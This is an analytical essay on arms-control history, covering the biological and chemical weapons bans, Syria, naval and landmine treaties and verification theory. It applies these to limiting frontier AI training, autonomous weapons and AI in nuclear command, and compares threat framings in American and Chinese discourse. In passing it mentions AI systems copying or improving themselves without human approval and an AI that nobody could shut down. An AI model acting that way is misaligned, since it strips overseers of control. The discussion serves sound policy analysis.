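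Biological weapons were also cheap to make. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had known Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger for years, argued that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from perfecting a weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. American research, he argued, would show them how to make it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this as a case in which a country's pursuit of its own interest made everyone safer.

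In terms of the game theory section's worked example, V (the prize for leading) and L (the loss from falling behind) were both small for the United States in 1969 because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose. An American programme also added to the danger by teaching others how to make the weapons. Restraint was therefore the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did, so Nixon did not need to trust Moscow and acted without waiting for a treaty.

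Public pressure mattered too. In 1968 nerve agent from an army test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. SIPRI describes "a rising tide of concern" that led to hearings in Congress and then to the review on which Nixon based his decision. In his announcement, he said mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". But he kept the army's lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and continued to allow tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

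### A treaty without inspectors

In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids them to develop, make or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on what the material is for, vaccine research can continue. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces this approach of judging material by its purpose to the disarmament conference of 1932–34.

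An outsider cannot easily tell what a laboratory's work is for. The same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so inspectors would have needed to enter the buildings and question the staff. Soviet leaders refused such inspections. The American government did not insist on them, since it had already given up its own weapons without any assurance from Moscow. The treaty allows a state to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

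The Soviet Union then broke the treaty. From about 1973 it built a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and produced some of these by the tonne.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists believed the Soviet account. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

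Soviet participants later said that many of them had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were continuing their programme in secret. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could hide its programme, and the United States could not prove that it had ended its own. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want the weapons, and in 1972 they would probably have rejected a treaty with inspections, leaving no ban at all.

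Other governments made biological weapons after signing the convention. South Africa ran a small secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors had exceptional powers to search Iraq after the war, but it still took them four years to get the government to admit that the programme had existed. The convention still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

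### The verified ban on chemical weapons

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops for much of the 1980–88 war. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people. UN investigators confirmed the use of gas in the war. The Security Council condemned it but did not punish Iraq, which several powerful governments preferred to Iran.

Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war, and then said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend itself. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger since the 1920s, when an American senator could openly argue that gas was kinder than bayonets. The comparison supports their view as far as what governments could say, but the taboo did not stop Iraq from gassing the people of Halabja.

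The attacks gave new urgency to the long-running negotiations on a complete ban, and the end of the Cold War made agreement possible. By then the superpowers had less reason to want the weapons. In 1985 the US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and reduce their arsenals. The following year President George H. W. Bush gave up the right to retaliate with gas, so the United States would rely on other weapons to respond to a chemical attack, as it already did for a biological one.

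States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Each party has to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that make them, then destroy both under inspection by a new organization in The Hague. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a search at short notice, though none has done so. The American chemical industry, which had fought the Geneva Protocol, supported this treaty and helped work out how the inspections would protect trade secrets.

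Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished destroying what it had declared in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The inspectors then confirmed that every declared stockpile in the world had been destroyed. This was self-restraint as defined earlier, and it was far more complete than any that Russia and the United States have accepted for nuclear weapons.

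### Syria and later violations

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. The United States estimated the toll at more than 1,400. President Barack Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

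Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observed that the use of gas had prompted other governments to act, although more than 100,000 earlier deaths had not. In a blog post that year, *taboo or not taboo*, he argued that the gas attack was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was so widespread.

Later events support only part of this. The Syrian government had kept some of its weapons. Investigators found that its forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions, including at Douma in 2018. The United States bombed an airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack and joined Britain and France in further strikes after Douma. Russia used its veto to end the UN's main investigation. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on its own people.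 Since that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities have agreed to help inspectors find what remains.

Russia has been accused of using chemical weapons since it finished destroying its declared stock. Britain blamed Russian agents for using a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, and Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in response. The United States has also accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies both charges. The denials fit Price's argument, as BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* presents it, that people who use gas but refuse to admit it help to keep its use abnormal. But if using gas and denying it counts as support for the taboo, it is hard to say what would count against it, except a government openly defending gas as an ordinary weapon.

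### When dread was enough

Dread of chemical and biological weapons helped to produce bans when governments doubted that they needed the weapons. Generals in the First World War had found gas disappointing, and Nixon had nuclear weapons for anything biological weapons might do. Truman was unwilling to do without the hydrogen bomb, even though his advisers dreaded it just as much.

But how useful a weapon seems is partly a matter of opinion. The Soviet Union also had a vast nuclear arsenal in 1972, and its leaders still wanted biological weapons. The ban on those weapons had no inspections and did not stop them. Inspections did not make Syria comply fully with the chemical weapons ban, but they led to the removal of most of the chemicals it had declared and gave other states evidence when it cheated.

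## Conditions under which feared weapons were limited, and whether AI meets them

Governments have tried to limit many weapons besides nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Researchers have compared dozens of these attempts, from the medieval crossbow to the laser, to learn why some limits lasted and others collapsed. Their work suggests seven conditions that favour limits, and the number AI meets depends on which use of AI a government wants to restrict.

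### Value, horror and simple rules

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work. Whether they want it depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems, which may be because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians or threatens political order. Whether the limit can work depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in battle, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to agree.

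Whether a feared weapon is limited depends most on how useful it is. In 1139 Pope Innocent II forbade Christians to use the crossbow against one another, and artists painted demons carrying it, but armies all over Europe were using it by the end of the century. The German army lost very little when it withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, after reports that enemy troops tortured captured soldiers who carried one.

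Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control and count only six as outright failures. This makes arms control look easier than it is, because the list leaves out every weapon that nobody tried to limit. They also grade generously, marking the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many small explosives, as "generally successful" although Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia have kept using them. The list is more useful for comparing limits that lasted with limits that failed than for estimating the chance of limiting something new.

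The bombing of cities shows why clear rules matter. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Polish cities anyway, since Poland could hardly strike back. But Hitler at first ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain. These targets were often in or near cities, and bombs were very inaccurate. In August 1940 some German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered mass raids on London, and neither side held back again.

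Price and Tannenwald attributed the difference between gas attacks and these raids to the stigma gas already carried. Scharre and Lamberth draw another explanation from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on a limit if it is simple enough for both to recognize. "No gas" was simple, but "no bombs on civilians, except near military targets" left room for accidents and arguments. Commanders could also keep gas locked in depots, while bombers flew every night. The two explanations are compatible, since a stigma against gas would have made "no gas" easier to settle on.

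Rules for submarine warfare failed because submarine crews could hardly follow them. Maritime law allowed a warship to sink an enemy merchant ship only after warning it and seeing to the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to warn a ship lost its main protection, and it had no room for survivors. Germany mostly followed the rules early in the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Governments restated the rules in 1930 and 1936, then abandoned them again in the Second World War.

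### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states reject arms control because inspectors who can see everything will also see how to attack. Fear of cheating alone would not explain the refusal, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

In their model, one state may try to build a weapon in secret while another watches it. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A finished weapon soon becomes known, and if the attempt fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to the whole saving, S, as a reward for compliance. G is the value of having the weapon compared with being caught. Leaving aside the discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

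[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The temptation to cheat, on the right, is 5. If the watching state detects 20% of failed attempts, the left side is 2.8, which is less than 5, so the other state cheats. The watching state has to detect about 44% of failed attempts before an agreement can hold.

Spies and satellites may be able to achieve the required 44% detection by themselves. If they can't, the state being watched has to admit inspectors, who may learn so much about its weaknesses that the watching state would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if inspections reveal that much before detection reaches 44%.

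Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. One case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, but American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had some.

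The theory also explains why the great powers limited battleships after the First World War but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and checking for this would have required inspectors inside the factory. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described its shortage of military supplies.

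The theory explains less when a government no longer wants the limit. Japan could check compliance with the naval treaties easily enough, but it left them because it resented being allowed fewer warships than Britain and the United States.

Most experience with verified arms limits comes from nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. He finds only two major non-nuclear ones since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that is no longer in operation.

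### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies are hardest to inspect. They studied 24 military technologies, several of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. For each case, they judged how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

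| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on spying or on restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements often need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

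Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Satellites moved into this corner during the 1970s as they became more capable and widely used. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American forces.

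They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and conclude that international agreements will fail to control military AI. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and many other weapons and products may use the same methods.

This prediction goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet they describe AI as this kind of technology. They also treat AI as one technology, although a drone that picks its own targets and a data centre that trains chatbots present different problems to an inspector.

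Their alternative is to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they build. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a drone attack, but it would be too late for an AI system that nobody could shut down.

### Seven conditions and five earlier cases

Together these studies suggest that limits are more likely when:

- the weapon brings little military gain, or the gain is doubtful
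- people consider it horrible or indiscriminate
- the rule draws a clear line
- each side can check the other at a tolerable cost
- few states have the weapon
- the main rivals are roughly equal
- the limit has influential supporters inside the countries that matter

States do not need friendly relations to limit weapons. A War on the Rocks article that covers more than the American–Russian experience finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

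| Condition | Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Rules for submarines | Limits on bombing cities | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban on landmines, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little military gain | No | No | Doubtful, but air forces expected a lot | Yes, since lasers that dazzle remain legal | Partly, since mines help to defend borders |
| Horror | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear line | Yes, tonnage and gun size | No | No | Yes | Yes, with exceptions in the small print |
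| Checking | Easy without inspectors | Sinkings were visible, but each side blamed the other | Raids were visible, but intentions were not | No formal system | Reports on stockpiles |
| Few holders | Yes, five powers | Fairly few | Fairly few | No, many armies could make them | No |
| Rough equality | In part, by a fixed ratio | No, Britain depended far more on shipping | Yes, between Britain and Germany | Mattered little | No |
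| Domestic supporters | Governments wanting to save money | Weak | Public opinion | The Red Cross and other campaigners | A large international campaign |
| **Result** | Held for about 14 years | Collapsed in both world wars | Collapsed in 1940 | Has held | Reduced stocks greatly, but several states have left |

The clearest difference, shown in the third row, is that the three limits that lasted at least a decade drew a clear line and the two that collapsed did not. The history of landmine agreements also supports this. A 1980 agreement allowed armies to lay mines if they kept them away from civilians or marked the minefields, and many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The 1997 treaty banned mines designed to kill or injure people, and states have since destroyed more than 53 million of them, although the United States, Russia and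 China never joined.

The table is a weak test because Scharre and Lamberth drew their conditions partly from the same cases, and five cases are too few to show how much each of seven conditions matters. Clear lines may stand out so much because the two rules that collapsed applied during total war, when governments were under the most pressure to break them, while the naval treaties applied in peacetime.

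Domestic support may also depend on timing. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. A campaign might therefore make little progress for years and then succeed when a government changes.

### Scoring three uses of AI

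In a 2019 article that Hatz reviews, Matthijs Maas drew lessons for military AI from nuclear arms control. He concluded that shared norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organized groups of experts can get arms control started. He also expected many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents, because complex systems fail in ways their operators cannot foresee. That risk gives a government a reason to limit its own systems even if it cares only about its own safety.

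The scores below are judgments about late 2026. "Frontier training" means training the most capable new models, and "autonomous weapons" means weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

| Condition | Frontier training | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military gain | Not met | Not met | Met for the launch decision, not for early warning |
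| Horror | Partly met, since the worst dangers are still predictions | Partly met | Met |
| Clear line | Partly met, by a cap on computing power | Partly met, since autonomy comes in degrees | Met for the launch decision only |
| Checking | Partly met, through chips and data centres | Not met | Not met |
| Few holders | Met for now | Not met | Met, nine states |
| Rough equality | Partly met, with China behind the United States | Partly met | Partly met, but matters less |
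| Domestic supporters | Partly met, with strong commercial interests on the other side | Partly met, with many armed forces opposed | Met, since leaders want to keep control |

**Nuclear command.** This is the easiest of the three to limit, at least for the final decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The limit in the Biden–Xi statement was clear, and both sides gave up very little by accepting it, because neither leader wanted a machine to make that decision. But the statement was not legally binding and did not provide for verification. It also left both countries free to use AI in early warning or planning, where an error could mislead the human who decides.

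Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe how a country uses AI in nuclear command. That matters less than usual because a mistaken launch would be disastrous for the country that made it, which gives each government its own reason to comply with a limit. Fear of the rival could weaken that reason. In the 1980s the Soviet Union feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders, so it built Perimeter, a system that would let a small crew order retaliation if the leaders were dead. Perimeter still relied on people, but it shows how fear of a sudden attack can make automation attractive.

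Autonomous weapons are much harder to limit because they are useful and many states can make them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control agreements depend on reciprocity because no outside authority can enforce them, and that reciprocity is harder to maintain when many actors have the technology. A legal drone might also differ from an illegal one only in its software, which an army could change after inspectors had left.

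Scharre and Lamberth suggest that if states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however intelligent. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whatever warheads they carried. Such a ban would be easier to check because inspectors would look for something visible, but it would be harder for armies to accept because they would also have to give up cheap drones that a person steers.

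Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, since it was adopted before any army had used such lasers on a large scale. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, considers it a poor precedent. The laser ban covered one narrow effect and left armies with good alternatives, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would cover a way of fighting that many armies want.

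Governments that want to limit autonomous weapons could also follow the example of the landmine treaty. Discussions of autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under a UN convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a single member can block a rule. Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle and persuaded willing governments to write a treaty outside the convention. A similar treaty could stigmatize autonomous weapons, but the states most likely to build them might not join. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls on scientists to help lead arms control, including through research on verification, a role much like that of Maas's expert groups.

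**Frontier training** has the largest expected benefits, so limits on it face the most resistance. Few actors can do it, because it requires huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Equality between rivals is a more serious problem. According to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on equality and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If one country could win the AI race and keep its lead permanently, there might be no similar basis for restraint.

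In a 2025 proposal that Hatz summarizes, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could create "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each could sabotage the other's AI projects, so neither would try to dominate through superintelligence. Restraint would then rest on equal vulnerability to sabotage rather than equal ability. But each side would have to detect a dangerous project in time and judge it correctly, so verification would remain a problem.

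### Can inspectors check a data centre?

Many proposals for limiting frontier training rely on monitoring chips, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. A large collection of chips takes up space and uses a lot of electricity, so unlike an algorithm, it can be detected from outside. Baker argues that governments could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as some successful nuclear ones by focusing on chips, if engineers develop the verification methods early enough.

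*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how thousands of advanced chips are used. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several of them at once. However, much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

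Hatz, citing work on the governance of computing power, reports that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to find. A trained model is also a file, so someone who steals its weights can run copies without repeating the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. Hatz also notes that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create a shared view of the danger.

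A cap on computing power also weakens with time, because developers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would restrict more companies. Export controls could undermine a later agreement if the targeted country responds by building its own chip supply, because the agreement would depend on production staying in a few places. Scharre and Lamberth expected the controls to have the opposite effect, keeping production concentrated and making chips easier to control.

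Data centres also present the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. One building may hold a company's next model, its customers' data and work for the armed forces. An inspector who could read everything would make cheating very difficult but could also steal all of it. A device that reported only whether a training run had exceeded the cap would, in terms of the model, raise τ without exposing many other secrets. American negotiators devised a similar solution for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

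### Limiting one part of a general-purpose technology

The most common objection to AI arms control is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. It has many peaceful uses, and people don't agree on what counts as AI. Scharre and Lamberth accept that a promise of "no AI" would be as unworkable as a promise of "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century.

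They reply that states did limit particular products of industrialization. Modern chemistry made poison gas possible, and governments banned the gas without banning chemistry. Everyone knew what a submarine or an aeroplane was, so the bans on submarine attacks and city bombing failed for other reasons. A government could likewise ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons without restricting its use in hospitals.

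The reply works best for specific military uses. It is weaker for frontier training, because the same training may make a model good at medicine, programming and weapons design, so a cap would also deprive its owners of some peaceful benefits. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem from the 1920s. The great powers could have made limits on tanks and military trucks easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have harmed their economies too much.

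A cap on frontier training would be less drastic than a ban on motor vehicles and more like a limit on building the most powerful engines, because it would apply only to the largest training runs. Existing models would stay in use, and smaller companies could keep building new ones. The cap could still block most of AI's future benefits if those come from the largest models, and governments that expect this will resist a cap even if it is easy to verify.

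Some of the obstacles may depend on how people design AI. Hatz cites Hickey's recommendation to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to distinguish in the late 1960s, when the missiles moved into underground silos and the rockets grew larger. Engineers might do something similar for AI by putting the largest training runs in separate, registered data centres, where inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

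### What fear contributes

Dread of a weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for a limit. The naval powers limited battleships mainly to save money, although nobody considered them unusually cruel. People did dread the bombing of cities, and the League of Nations unanimously condemned it in 1938, but restraint lasted less than a year once war began.

Dread of a weapon can still lead governments to consider limiting it. The landmine ban might never have happened if campaigners had not shown the public what mines did to civilians. Fear of retaliation, by contrast, helps prevent a weapon's use, and Scharre and Lamberth think it matters more than law once a war has started. It does less to prevent development, since a state that completes a decisive weapon first may not have to fear retaliation.

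Fear of a rival can also undo a limit, even when the weapon is as horrible as before. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and MAG, a charity that clears mines, listed Finland and Poland as due to follow in January and February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that the governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They feared Russia more than they had when they joined. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) describes as unprecedented.

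A frightening accident might not lead governments to limit AI, though some people expect it to. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms did much to encourage arms limits, even when errors made officials fear an imminent nuclear attack. The Cuban missile crisis did help produce the hotline and the test ban, but it was public, and the superpowers had limits available that they could check and accept. After a serious AI accident, governments would still need a way to check each other's data centres, and China would still have to decide whether to accept a limit that left it behind.

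## How officials, scientists and the press describe AI as a threat

The effect of a warning may depend on whether people fear AI or a rival who has it, so it matters which fear officials, scientists and journalists express. Researchers have looked for both fears in government reports, public statements and news articles, mostly by counting words and phrases.

### Two vocabularies in Washington

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations, individual experts and news outlets, mainly CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

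"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. "Regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once. "Catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization", so the people who wrote about catastrophe were mostly not the ones writing about armed forces.

Within the government, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both threat-based language, which names an opponent, and risk-based language, which is mostly about monitoring and regulation. Their main example of risk-based language is President Biden's 2023 executive order. They contrast it with a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. They counted 696 references to China in that report. They cite the commission's 2019 interim report, which was followed by a final report in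 2021.

| Share of all codings in the document | Executive order | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which informs members of Congress, used even more military language, with 43.7% of its codings under "militarization". Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI and development, used neither kind of security language.

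Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from each institution's purpose, since defence bodies look for enemies and regulatory departments look for risks. They also consider whether the difference depends on the president, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But Trump's 2020 order on AI in the federal government was mainly risk-based, and they had too few documents to settle the question. The type of document also matters, because an order that tells agencies to write rules will contain a lot about regulation whatever its drafters fear.

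The risk-based language of 2023 may have been fairly new. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020, found minimal attention to events or indicators that highlighted social and ethical concerns.

Companies have also adopted the language of rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds it throughout the major AI companies' advice to the Trump administration on its 2025 AI Action Plan. In its submission, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

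### Scientists who speak for humanity

Most of the scientific texts described humanity as the thing under threat. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China and Western countries agree on joint statements. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the statements from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. Words such as "humanity", "global", "international" and "catastrophic" recur in all three. "Catastrophic" is more urgent than the language in the government documents.

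The Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, or helping people design weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and called for research on how to verify each other's safety claims.

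Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the scientists' statements "risk-based macrosecuritization" because the scientists mostly propose research, standards and international agreements. In Corry's stricter usage, the statements would not count as securitization, because the scientists do not ask for emergency powers. The one-sentence statement of 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war comes closer to emergency language.

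Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the dialogues as American technical discourse, which is misleading because many of the signatories work in China. A statement that scientists from both countries must sign is unlikely to name either country as the threat. It reflects what they could agree on, and some signatories may describe the threat differently when they advise their own governments.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" named the "free world" as the thing to protect, rather than humanity as a whole, and China as the main danger. Some critics of talk about extinction kept humanity as the referent object. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, for example, dismissed fears of extinction as fiction but still called on policymakers to regulate AI's "real risks".

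### Counting the arms race in the news

*Mainframes* (2020), a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, was an early count of how often journalists describe AI development as a race. It covered more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles with a "competition" frame grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain events. Among the Americans who used it to call for action, the largest groups came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

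*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the count to 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and compared four frames.

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
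| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Of the four themes, "killer robots" comes closest to a warning on behalf of humanity, because its search terms included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". It was almost as common as competition in 2015 but was the rarest of the four by 2020, so competition was the more common theme years before ChatGPT.

But neither theme was common. About 97% of the articles contained none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting. The competition count includes ordinary business rivalry, because the search looked for "AI" close to words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race". PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was the largest source of the frame, with 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, so at least some of the apparent talk of an arms race was probably corporate advertising.

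Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that the volume of AI news grew greatly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that language about dangers and risks made up a significantly larger share of it. They add that such counts cannot establish what caused the change.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models stated the moral of each article. North American articles were much more likely to have a moral about risk, greed or bias, and less likely to stress competitiveness or cooperation. Adjusting for how negative the articles were reduced the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Piper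 and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a habit of telling negative stories.

Piper and Pearman's adjustment probably goes too far, because an article about a real danger of AI is bound to be negative, and adjusting for that removes some of the concern they wanted to measure. Their comparison with other news is more convincing. In North America, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative by their model's estimate, compared with 40.8% of articles about other subjects. American reporters were more negative about AI than Chinese or Indian reporters, but they were even more negative about other subjects. The study did not count mentions of an AI race. It also used only English-language outlets, so its Chinese articles are not what most people in China read.

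### Safety, security and stability in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to prevent accidents, protect the state, or both.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was securitizing AI, or presenting it as a matter of national security, to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng attributed this to long-standing anxiety about China's technology, the leadership's concern for regime security, and growing tension with other great powers. Zeng expected securitization to persuade its mainly domestic audience but warned that it could turn China inward and harm the industry it was meant to build.

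According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), ChatGPT made Chinese leaders fear both losing ground to the United States and the spread of ideas hostile to the regime. The government responded to the second fear with rules for generative AI that limit what China's own companies may release, a narrow form of self-restraint. This shows that fear of a technology can lead a government to restrict it even during a rivalry, although the fear in this case was about political control rather than the survival of humanity.

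State media seldom convey fear of AI itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of state-aligned Chinese outlets that found national pride and optimism throughout and almost no mention of risk. This is compatible with Zeng's account, since pride is more useful than warnings to a government that wants people to build AI faster.

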